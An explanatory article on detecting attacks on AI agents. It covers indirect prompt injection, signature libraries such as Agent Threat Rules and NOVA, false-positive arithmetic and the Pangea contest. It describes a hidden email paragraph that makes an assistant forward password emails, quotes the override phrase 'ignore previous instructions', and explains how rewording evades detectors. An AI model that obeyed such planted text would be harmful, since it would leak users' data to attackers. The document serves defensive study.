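# Detecting attacks on AI systems with AI: signature libraries, anomaly monitoring and hijacked agents

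## Attacks on AI agents and how detectors are scored

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email search, file access or a web browser. A tool's output often contains text that neither the agent's developer nor its user wrote, and some of it may be instructions from an attacker. Companies that deploy agents therefore use detectors, which are programs that examine text or behaviour and raise an alarm when it resembles an attack. Much of the vocabulary for describing detectors comes from intrusion detection, the older practice of spotting break-ins on computers and networks. The arithmetic that explains why a detector can score well in tests and still be nearly useless in practice also comes from that field.

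### An assistant reads its email

A user might ask an assistant with access to her mailbox for a summary of her unread mail. The assistant calls its email-search tool, which returns a dozen messages, including one from a stranger that looks like a delivery notice. The message also contains a paragraph below the notice, in white type on a white background, instructing any AI system that processes it to find emails about account passwords and forward them to an outside address. The user doesn't see this paragraph, but the assistant receives it because the tool returns a message's text whatever its colour.

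The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security people call it indirect because it arrives in content the model reads as part of its work. It does no harm if the assistant ignores it and writes the summary, but an assistant that forwards the emails has become a hijacked agent, one that carries out an attacker's instructions with the access its user gave it. The attacker did not have to steal a password or break into the mail server. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2025, uses much the same test. In its scenarios, an agent working on a legitimate user task meets data containing a malicious "injection task", and the evaluators count the agent as hijacked if it completes the injection task.

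In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the prompt himself, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal the private instructions its developer gave it. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, often by describing a fictional situation in which the restrictions do not apply. The two overlap in technique, but for a detector the important difference is who the adversary is. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim of an indirect injection, which comes from a third party such as the sender of an email.

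Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it, but they showed that attackers could instead plant text where a model was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions invisible to a human looking at the same web page. They also listed email assistants as targets. An assistant that can both read and send mail could leak personal data and pass the injection on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

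Developers have since trained their models to resist such text, with partial success. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Results from so many attempts are little guide to how often an ordinary email would hijack an agent, but they show that a company cannot rely on the model alone to prevent hijacking.

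### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

When the assistant summarises the mail, its input is one long sequence of text that contains the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then the twelve messages. The model works by predicting what comes next, based on the whole sequence.

Older software had a problem that looks identical, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the instruction in advance and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database engine never interprets as an instruction.

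No equivalent cure exists for language models, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers against assuming one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the agency in December, David C (2025) explains that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the difference, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that the model predicts. He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that the sensible aim is to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

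Developers label each stretch of text with its source, such as the user or a tool, and train the model to give tool text no authority. The labels help, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, whatever its label. An email that sounds like a user giving an order therefore gets some of a user's authority. The paper measured this confusion about sources with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time when the probes registered the least confusion and 70% of the time when they registered the most.

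*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of these attacks is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space, unless something enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not set a minimum rate at which attacks must succeed, and it leaves open whether new architectures might solve the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several candidates, including blocks of text that the model can read but that cannot authorise an action.

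Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can do damage through the arguments an agent passes to its tools, without the agent obeying any outside instruction. If a user asks her assistant to pay an invoice that carries a criminal's account number, the assistant sends the criminal the money by doing what she asked. A detector that looks for instructions in the invoice would find none.

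### Where a detector can sit

There are four places around the email assistant where a company could put a detector, and each gives it different evidence:

- On the user's prompt, before the model receives it. Jailbreaks and direct injections pass through here. In the email case the detector would see only a request to summarise unread mail, and it would be right to let that through.
- On tool outputs, between the tool and the model. Here the detector examines the twelve messages, and it can withhold the stranger's before the model ever processes it.
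- On the model's response, meaning both the text for the user and any tool call the model proposes. The detector sees an order to forward password emails to an unknown address and can block it before anything leaves the mailbox.
- On the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls and outputs in one session. Searching for old emails is normal and so is forwarding one. Doing both after a request for a summary is odd, and only the whole sequence makes that visible.

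Commercial products place their checks at slightly different points. Microsoft's documentation lists four points where its guardrails can intervene: user input, the tool call an agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool points apply only to agents, and Microsoft labels them as previews. OpenAI gives developers input, output and tool guardrails, plus a separate way to pause the agent until a person approves a sensitive step such as a cancellation or a shell command. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is finer-grained, with eight points from the agent's startup to its shutdown. At each one, a policy can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it.

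None of these schemes lists the trace as a separate point, since a company has to accumulate a trace over time. David C advises logging enough to do so, potentially the model's full input and output together with its tool use, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection working, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early. A detector placed later in the process has more evidence but less time to act on it. If it examines the trace only after the session has ended, it is too late to stop passwords from being stolen.

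### Signatures and anomalies

Wherever it sits, a detector needs some notion of what an attack looks like, and intrusion detection settled on two such notions decades ago. Denning (1987) proposed watching a computer's audit records, its running log of who did what, for abnormal patterns of use. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each subject, such as a user, normally behaves towards each object, such as a file, and uses rules to pick out departures from it. She designed the model to be independent of any particular system or type of intrusion, which is partly why it carries over so readily when the subject is the assistant and the object is the mailbox.

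Anomaly monitoring flags behaviour that departs from what is normal or expected. The alternative is to check for signatures, which are patterns written in advance to match known attacks. A signature library is a maintained collection of signatures. Current libraries for AI agents store them in structured rule files, much as antivirus products do.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the expected strengths and weaknesses of signatures and anomaly monitoring. Signatures catch known attacks quickly but have difficulty with new ones, and somebody must keep the library up to date. Anomaly monitoring can catch novel attacks and the abuse of legitimate privileges, which is what a hijacked agent commits. Its weaknesses include the computing power it uses and the chance that a patient attacker will gradually train the system to classify malicious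 activity as normal. The test results Axelsson collected supported some of these expectations. In a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, signature systems detected a much smaller share of attacks that were new to them. The anomaly detectors he reviewed raised false alarms at least ten times as often as he considered tolerable.

Natural-language attacks are hard to catch with signatures because a writer can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C is wary of any defence that relies on blocking known phrases for that reason. But attackers seem not to have needed much variety so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 characteristic phrases, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from just 54 templates.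 Some of that uniformity must come from the method, since a search for known phrases finds texts that contain them. Still, the result suggests that a signature library would catch many of the injections on the web today, but far fewer of those written by a determined attacker who had studied the library.

Many newer detectors fall between the two traditions. A classifier is trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, and it scores how likely each new input is to be an attack. Like a signature library, it is based on known attacks, but it can flag wording that nobody has listed. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that the operator asks whether an input or action is an attack.

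### Threshold, detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

A detector that produces scores needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 emails with injections and 1,000 without. At a low threshold, it flags 900 of the injected emails and 50 of the harmless ones. The detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of attacks it flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, here 5%. The company then raises the threshold without changing the classifier, which now flags 700 injected emails and 2 harmless ones, so the rates fall to 70% and 0.2%.

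A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Axelsson gives the example of a rule that calls anything with a big red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Engineers often compare detectors by the whole ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds.

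The person who answers the alarms cares about how likely an alarm is to be real. This is precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. In the company's test, precision at the low threshold was 900 out of 950, or 95%. But the company chose to make half of its test emails malicious, which is not the case in any real mailbox.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson introduces the problem with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the sick. Overlooking how common the condition is to begin with, known as its base rate, is called the base-rate fallacy.

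For detectors the relation follows from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool outputs a day, and one in every 10,000 contains an injection. Then 100 outputs are injected and 999,900 are harmless. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is about 0.8%. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, the day's false alarms would keep about 40 analysts busy for a full shift. If the detector blocks whatever it flags, it interrupts legitimate work 9,999 times. Because an agent may read many outputs during one task, the share of tasks disturbed will be well above 1%.

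The table varies the assumptions, always for a million outputs a day.

| Share injected | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 80% | 0.01% | about 6 | about 100 | 6% |
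| 1 in 2 | 80% | 1% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Catching every attack barely raises the precision. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold raises it to about 44%. This assumes the detection rate stays at 80%, which is optimistic if the company reduces false positives only by raising the threshold. The fourth row shows the result if the detection rate also halves. The last row shows the same detector as the first row, on a test set that is half attacks.

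Overall accuracy, the share of all inputs a detector classifies correctly, is not useful here because a detector that never raises an alarm would classify 99.99% of these outputs correctly.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation of his day, with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion appearing in about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He worried most about the person monitoring the alarms. No one had run the relevant experiments in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. He judged that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, a standard that even the 44% row fails to meet.

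The injection rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the best available measurement, for the open web, is lower. In their main source, a public archive of web pages, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower bound, because a phrase search misses injections that are worded differently. It also may not match the rate that a given agent encounters. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, so a tool that passes on only the visible text would never deliver them. Many came from site owners who wanted AI crawlers to leave their content alone, which not everyone would call an attack. An attacker who wants a particular company's data will write to that company's mailboxes, where the rate could be far higher for a week and then drop to zero.

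The same study contains a real example of this arithmetic. The phrase search matched 20,350 pages in the archive, but 10,674 of them contained no injection. Across 1.2 billion pages, that is a false-positive rate of roughly one in 112,000, far lower than any in the table. Even so, only 12,075 of the 27,860 individual matches were real injections, a precision of 43%.

Google ran into this problem in a scan of the public web, published in April 2026. Most of what its first searches found was harmless, much of it research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Its researchers then worked in stages. They used signatures to pick out candidate pages, used Google's Gemini model to classify whether the suspicious text belonged to the document or looked out of place, and had people check what was left. Staging helps because each step raises the base rate for the next one. If a second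 detector with the same 80% and 1% rates examined the 10,079 alarms from the table's first row, it would pass on 64 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 39%, but would miss 16 more attacks. This assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and they may well not. For example, an article that quotes an injection to explain it could fool both. Google also had time for a manual check because nobody was waiting for the result, whereas a detector on a live email assistant has to finish before the assistant takes its next step.

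## Agent Threat Rules: an open library of attack signatures

Google's scan began with signatures because matching text against a pattern takes very little time, and the same speed makes them practical in front of a live agent. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open library of signatures for AI agents. Adam Lin maintains it, and anyone can use the rules for free. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Agent Threat Rules*, discloses that Lin also founded PanGuard, which sells a commercial implementation. The project publishes its bad scores along with its good ones, so it shows unusually clearly what text patterns catch and miss.

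### The parts of a rule

Each rule is a short file in YAML, a format for structured data that people can read without special software. The project's README from late May 2026, Agent Threat Rules' *agent-threat-rules*, prints one as an example, a rule against attempts to override a model's instructions. Its main parts are:

- **Identifier.** ATR-2026-00001 gives the year and a serial number. Every alarm carries it, so two companies with different products can tell that they have met the same attack.
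- **Target and field.** These tell the engine where to look. The example applies to messages between an agent and its tools and inspects their content. Other rules inspect a user's prompt, the arguments of a tool call or an agent's configuration.
- **Regular expression.** This is a pattern that stands for a set of strings. The one in the example matches "ignore previous instructions", with or without "all" in the middle, in capitals or lower case.
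- **Severity.** The scale runs from informational to critical, and the example rates as high.
- **Test cases.** The author supplies attacks that must trigger the rule and harmless texts that must not. The harmless text here asks the reader to ignore a typo in a previous message, which shares two words with the attack.

An experimental rule needs at least one test of each kind, and a stable rule needs five. Most rules also refer to entries in public catalogues of attack techniques. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, cites individual ATR rules by number, including one for tampering with an agent's memory.

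### How the engine evaluates an event

A program called the engine applies the rules to one event at a time, such as a user's prompt or a tool's response. It skips drafts, retired rules and rules meant for other kinds of event, then tests the rest against the fields they name. In Agent Threat Rules' Python version, *pyATR*, a condition can be a regular expression, plain text or a numeric comparison, and a rule can require any or all of its conditions to match. For each matching rule, the engine returns the rule's identifier and severity. The surrounding software then blocks the event, issues a warning or only logs it.

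The engine doesn't use a language model, so the same input always gives the same result. It also has no memory, so it cannot detect an attacker who wins an agent's trust over twenty messages if none is suspicious alone. In October, Cisco released Quarry, a separate rule language for attacks that emerge only across a sequence of harmless actions (Townsend, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

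Lin modelled the format on two older ones, YARA and Sigma. YARA is a language for describing malware by the text and byte patterns in its files. Sigma is a format for rules about log entries, and its users can translate one rule into the query languages of many security products. ATR likewise has a command that exports its rules to the log-search systems Splunk and Elasticsearch. Neither older format has a concept of a prompt or a tool call. A YARA rule could find an injection's wording in a saved file, but its author could not restrict it to text that a tool had just returned to an agent.

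### Who has merged the rules

Four organisations had taken up the rules by 21 May 2026. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project for controlling what agents do, accepted 15 rules as a trial on 13 April and 287 on 26 April, with a weekly automatic update. Cisco AI Defense added the full set to its scanner for agent skills. Gen Digital, the parent company of Norton and Avast, merged a rule pack into its Sage product. MISP, a platform on which incident-response teams share threat data, added a description of the threats and a set of tags. These let analysts label an attack with ATR's rule numbers but don't detect attacks by themselves.

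Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* notes that adopters add their own names to the project's list without the maintainers' prior approval. The merges are public, so there is little doubt that they happened. They show that engineers at these companies thought the rules were worth having, but not that the rules have stopped attacks.

Developers who use Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can add the rules as a plugin. According to the ADK documentation, the plugin checks the user's message, the full request to the model and the arguments of every tool call, and by default it blocks on any match with a severity of high or above. Severity is an odd basis for blocking, because it describes how bad an attack would be if it were real, and most matches for a catastrophic attack can still be false alarms.

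### Two rules in 2 hours 16 minutes

On 7 May 2026 Microsoft's security team disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. One let attackers run code, and the other let them write a file that the computer would run at startup. Four days later, at 06:07 UTC, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed a change to the Agent Governance Toolkit. The change included four test fixtures, which are stored sample attacks, that ATR was expected to detect. ATR had no rules for these flaws. At 08:24 the project released a version with two new rules, and it gives the total time as 2 hours 16 minutes.

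The two new rules matched only two of the four fixtures they had been written to catch. Agent Threat Rules' home page presents the episode as proof that Copilot's assumption was correct, but according to the README, the coverage is partial and an automated agent's proposal is not an endorsement by Microsoft. The speed is the best argument for signatures, since nobody retrains a classifier in two hours. But the two hours are counted from the proposal, which came four days after the flaws became public.

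### The measurements of May 2026

The project ran its rules over some twenty collections of text on 23 May. Several come from garak, NVIDIA's open-source tool for firing known attacks at a model. The most informative results are these:

| Test set | Samples | Contents | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in-the-wild jailbreaks | 650 | Jailbreaks collected from real use | 98.0% |
| garak, all probe families | 3,475 | 23 families of attack, some encoded or garbled | 38.5% |
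| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | Adversarial prompts | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | Injections mixed with harmless prompts | 63.2% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | Academic adversarial rewordings | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | Academic adversarial rewordings | 0.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Plain requests for harmful content | 1.3% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Plain requests for harmful content | 2.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Plain requests for harmful content | 5.0% |

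The project advertises the score in the first row. Signatures can match well-known jailbreaks because people copy their text. The second row includes attack families that the project chose not to target, such as encoded text. The README treats both scores as valid measurements on different sets of text, but attackers can still use the untargeted families.

PINT is a benchmark that the security company Lakera built from data no model, including its own, had directly trained on. The project later corrected its use of the PINT label. In its June README, it calls its test set "PINT-format" and says the prompts came from public samples by Lakera and another company, deepset. So 63.2% is a usable score on 850 public prompts, but it isn't comparable with scores on Lakera's own benchmark.

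AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench instead test whether a model refuses requests such as how to make a bomb. Simply asking for something forbidden isn't an attempt to override anyone's instructions, so a library of injection patterns has nothing to detect. The project is right that low scores on these benchmarks are not a failure of the library.

However, the rules also detected 99.1% of 4,957 red-teaming attempts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection, in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. This result, which the table leaves out, is hard to explain if regular expressions cannot catch requests for harm in ordinary language. Perhaps the project drew rules from the same collection, or picked samples that suited the rules. In either case, the 99.1% would measure how well the rules fit texts that their authors already had.

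### Why every rule passes and the library still misses

Lin told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests, including in the runs that scored zero. A rule's author writes both the pattern and its tests, so a pass shows only that the pattern does what the author intended. The tests don't measure whether it catches attacks the author did not think of.

Natural language offers many ways to reword a command. If an attacker has ten ways to say "ignore", ten to say "previous" and ten to say "instructions", they can form 1,000 three-word commands with much the same meaning, and the example rule matches only one. A pattern containing all thirty words could match all 1,000, but it would also flag a manager's email telling staff to disregard earlier guidance, and it would still miss the same command phrased as a polite question. Agent Threat Rules' *Data, benchmarks,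 and honest limitations* acknowledges that rewording can get past any regular expression, and gives the example of a polite sentence asking the model to set aside the guidance it received earlier.

A model responds to the meaning of the reworded command, while the pattern compares only letters. This explains why the scores for PromptBench and PromptInject, which the project describes as sets of paraphrases, are exactly zero, with no rule matching any of the 4,360 samples.

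The same list of limitations covers attacks in languages other than English, which no rule originally detected. Later releases include some rules for attacks in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Ambiguous commands, also on the list, are harder to handle. "Delete all records" may be an attack or an administrator's ordinary request, and pattern matching cannot distinguish the two without information about who is allowed to delete what.

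### False positives on harmless text

Nearly every row of the May results shows a false-positive rate of 0.0%, but for most of them the figure is meaningless because the test set contains only attacks. With no harmless text to flag, the rate is zero divided by zero, which the project records as 0 and explains in a note. The 100% precision in those rows is also uninformative, because every alarm on an attack-only set is correct, even from a detector that flags everything. PromptBench is listed with 100% precision even though the rules raised no alarms on it.

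Agent Threat Rules' README for version 3.5.0 reports a proper measurement from June, in which the library's default setting flagged about 9% of 65,000 harmless samples. The same setting flagged 0.25% of the harmless prompts in the PINT-format set. The false-positive rate evidently depends a great deal on the harmless text used, so a company would have to measure it on its own text.

At a 9% false-positive rate, the million tool outputs a day from the last section would produce about 90,000 false alarms. If one output in 10,000 contained an injection and the rules caught 64% of those, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

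Version 3.5.0 introduced a strict setting for automatic blocking. It uses only the most mature rules and adds a second check on the meaning of the text before raising an alarm. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.24%, or 2,400 false alarms a day in the same example. Even if the strict setting caught all 100 injections, only 4% of its alarms would be real, and the project warns that it catches fewer attacks than the default. The detection rates in the project's tables are for the default setting, which has a 9% false-positive rate.

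### A scan of 96,096 agent skills

The best evidence on real attacks comes from agent skills. A skill is a published package of instructions, usually built around a file named SKILL.md, that teaches a task to any agent that loads it. A malicious skill can tell the agent to fetch malware or hand over passwords. In April 2026 the project ran its rules over 96,096 skills from public registries and flagged about 1,300 (1.35%).

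According to the README, 751 of the flagged skills were confirmed malware, which gives a precision of at least 57.7%, since some of the other 550 or so may also be malicious. The home page instead gives 552 confirmed out of 1,302 flagged after manual review, which would put precision at 42%. The README's figure looks more likely, because the home page attributes 703 skills to just three publishers it calls threat actors, which is already more than 552. Somebody may have confused the confirmed skills with the remainder, since 1,302 minus 751 is 551.

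If those 703 skills were all malicious, three publishers account for 94% of the confirmed malware. Signatures did well here because the attackers repeated themselves, as did the people who wrote most of the web injections in the study by Khodayari and colleagues. This repetition also means that the 751 hits are closer to a handful of discoveries than to 751.

Precision was far higher than in the last section's examples because malicious skills are common, making up at least one in 128 of those scanned. The false-positive rate was at most about 0.6%. At that rate, if only one input in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be under 2% even if the rules caught every attack. Nobody labelled the roughly 94,800 skills that passed, so the scan's detection rate is unknown. The project had reported 100% detection and 97.0% precision on its own set of 498 labelled skill files.

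### What more rules bought

An early release had 61 rules. Lin (2026) reported in *With ATR, the First Open Detection Standard for AI Agent Threats* that this release detected 39.9% of the attacks in the 850-sample set, with 99.4% precision. By late May the library had between 421 and 450 rules (the README gives several totals) and detected 63.2%. In June it had 652 rules and detected 63.6%.

The published rates are consistent with a test set of 451 attacks and 399 harmless prompts, and one false alarm per release. If those counts are right, the three releases caught 180, 285 and 287 attacks. The second release caught 105 more attacks than the first after adding at least 360 rules, and the third caught two more after adding at least another 200.

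The newer rules did raise the HackAPrompt score, from 66.0% to 69.6%. The way the project makes rules helps explain the uneven results. When a slower check that looks at meaning catches a new attack, an automated pipeline turns the attack into a regular expression, which catches that attack and its close copies. Agent Threat Rules credits this pipeline with the growth from 462 rules to 652 and says it replaces a 500-millisecond inference with a 5-millisecond match. On garak's in-the-wild jailbreaks, the detection rate fell from 98.0% to 97.2%, about five samples, after the maintainers retired one rule for a variant of a famous jailbreak.

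Rule counts are a poor guide to coverage in other libraries too. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) gathered 115,209 existing rules for a scanner of agent skills, mostly general-purpose ones for malware and software backdoors. Removing duplicates and unusable rules left 58,674.

### NOVA: signatures with three tiers

NOVA, an open-source framework by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, keeps the idea of a written, shareable rule but lets the rule match more than text. Writing as fr0gger, in *NOVA*, Roccia describes rules modelled on YARA's syntax that can contain three kinds of test:

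- Keywords are exact phrases or regular expressions, as in ATR.
- Semantic tests compare the input with a sentence that describes the attack. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the test succeeds if the two lists are similar enough. The author of the rule sets the threshold, for instance 0.75.
- Language-model tests put a question in plain English to a judge model, such as whether the prompt asks for remote control of a computer, and require a minimum confidence in the answer.

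A final line, the condition, combines the tests with "and" and "or".

The extra tiers make scans slower. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, the guide to a NOVA tool for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives scan times of about 1 millisecond with keywords alone, 50 milliseconds with semantic tests and 500 to 2,000 milliseconds with a language model. One machine scanning a million tool outputs in turn would need about 17 minutes, 14 hours, or 6 to 23 days, respectively. A company can spread the load over many machines, but a user still waits for each check. An agent that makes 40 tool calls in a task would take about 2 seconds longer with the semantic tier and 20 to 80 seconds longer with the language model.

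A rule can reduce computation by running the slower tests only when a keyword has matched. David Greenwood of the threat-intelligence firm dogesec publishes such a rule for detecting prompts that ask for a program that takes commands over a network connection. It fires if the prompt contains the word "socket" and either the semantic test or the judge model also matches. The rule therefore misses any rewording that drops "socket", although Greenwood argues that NOVA rules keep working when attackers reword their prompts. Replacing "and" with "or" would catch those rewordings, but every input would need the slower tests, and the false alarms of all three tiers would add up. The rule's semantic threshold is also only 0.2, which is so loose that without the keyword requirement it would probably match a lot of ordinary discussion of programming.

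The Claude Code tool runs after each tool call and, on a match, adds a warning for the model that names the rule and advises against following the suspicious text. It does not block what it flags, so a false alarm does little harm. However, the warning is in the same sequence of text as the injection, so its effect depends on whether the model follows the warning or the injection.

### PromptIntel and indicators of prompt compromise

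Security teams have long shared indicators of compromise, such as a malicious file's fingerprint or an attacker's network address, so that others can search for them in their own records. Roccia (2025), in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!*, proposed treating prompts the same way, in response to an Anthropic report on criminals who had misused Claude. Roccia praised the report but complained that it left out the prompts, so other companies had nothing to search for. With help from AI models, Roccia guessed what the prompts might have been and wrote NOVA rules based on those guesses.

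Roccia calls these signs indicators of prompt compromise. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises the four kinds: manipulation of the model, which covers injections and jailbreaks; misuse of its ordinary abilities, such as writing malware; suspicious patterns, such as a template that keeps recurring; and abnormal output, such as a reply that contains a password.

PromptIntel is Roccia's public database of such indicators. The record that Greenwood reproduces concerns the same kind of remote-control program. It contains the full text of the prompt, a severity, a category, the model involved, the fingerprints of six related malware files and a NOVA rule to detect similar prompts. Companies can load the records into the systems where they keep other threat data. Filigran makes one such system, and its connector turns each record into an indicator that matches the exact text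 of the prompt. It adds a second indicator containing the NOVA rule if the record has one. Greenwood thinks the exact-text indicator is nearly useless for detection because changing one word defeats it.

The second kind of indicator can match honest requests as well as malicious ones, and better matching will not solve this. One of the prompts that Roccia reconstructed, for a gang that ran fake job offers, is a request to make a job posting sound professional and like native English. Many honest recruiters make the same request. A rule that caught every rewording of it would flag them all, so a detector would need information about the account, beyond the prompt itself, to identify the gang.

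## CrowdStrike: from a catalogue of attacks to a commercial product

Roccia had to guess at the criminals' prompts because Anthropic had not published them. Companies that sell detectors face a similar problem, since they need many examples of attacks and victims seldom share theirs. Several companies collect examples by inviting the public to attack a chatbot. CrowdStrike, a large American security company whose software watches for intruders on laptops and servers, acquired one such collection by buying Pangea, a start-up that sold guardrails for AI applications. The two companies announced the deal in September 2025.

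### Pangea's escape rooms

In March 2025 Pangea ran a month-long contest with $10,000 in prizes. More than 800 people from 85 countries sent a chatbot 329,937 prompts, trying to make it reveal secret phrases. The game had eleven levels in three virtual rooms, and each room added a kind of defence. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) breaks the results down by level. An attempt in this table is a whole session with the chatbot, which could include several prompts.

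| Levels | Defences | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Instructions to the model to keep the secret | 2,673 | 27,887 | 8.7% |
| 5 | Instructions only, but harder to beat | 305 | 77,679 | 0.4% |
| 6–9 | Instructions, plus filters on prompts and responses | 116 | 81,173 | 0.14% |
| 10 | As above, with only "yes" or "no" allowed as an answer | 0 | 17,848 | 0% |
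| 11 | Instructions and filters, plus an injection detector | 1 | 32,068 | 0.003% |

Gamble (2025), in *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities*, concluded that layered defences cut successful attacks by orders of magnitude. The averages for each room support this better than the results for each level do. Level 5 had no filters, yet its success rate was slightly below the 0.6% of level 6, the first level with filters. The instructions evidently mattered a lot, and so did the players, since those who reached the later rooms had more practice.

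The detector on level 11 combined hand-written rules, classifiers and specialised language models. Of the 86 people who tried it, only Joey Melo, a professional penetration tester, got through, and he spent two days working out how the defences behaved. That is an impressive result, but the 0.003% rate is based on a single success. The rate is also little help in predicting what a second attacker could do with Melo's solution. Pangea warns that the same prompt can fail 99 times and work on the hundredth, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

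CrowdStrike has analysed more than 300,000 adversarial prompts through its purchase of Pangea, according to its article *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). The article does not name Pangea's contest, but the number closely matches it. If these are the same prompts, none of them is an indirect injection, the subject of the article, because Pangea's players could only type to the chatbot and could not plant text in an email or a web page.

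The game shaped the collection in other ways. Every player wanted a secret phrase, so the prompts contain little about making an agent send money or delete files. Pangea gave higher scores for shorter attacks, and some winning prompts were a single word. Pangea notes that prompts this short tend to cause false alarms because they give a detector too little context. Players also wrote small talk to distract the chatbot, so a company that labelled every prompt as an attack would train its classifier to flag small talk.

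### A numbered catalogue of techniques

Pangea had a taxonomy of attacks before the sale, and CrowdStrike has kept extending it. CrowdStrike counted over 150 techniques on 4 December 2025, over 180 on 15 December and over 200 in July 2026. Attackers are unlikely to have invented about thirty techniques in eleven days, so the count must partly reflect how CrowdStrike sorts and publishes them.

CrowdStrike's *What is prompt injection?* groups the techniques into four classes and recommends ways to detect each:

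- **Overt approaches** openly order the model to drop its instructions. CrowdStrike suggests scanning the input with regular expressions and machine learning.
- **Indirect injection methods** bring the instructions in through a document, web page or tool output. Here the advice is to label text by source, strip out anything hidden and look for commands in places where commands do not belong.
- **Social or cognitive attacks** work on the model's judgement with role play, urgency or a false claim of authority. A classifier can look for these cues, and the application can demand fresh authorisation for anything that needs special access.
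- **Evasive approaches** disguise the text, for instance by encoding it or swapping letters for lookalikes. The software should convert text to a standard form before scanning it.

These classes overlap. For example, an email can carry an encoded message that claims to come from the legal department. CrowdStrike therefore gives separate identifiers to the delivery (IM, for injection method) and the wording (PT, for prompting technique), so one attack can have several identifiers. The highest numbers in the July announcement are PT0201 and IM0018. If CrowdStrike numbers its entries consecutively, the catalogue has about eleven prompting techniques for each injection method.

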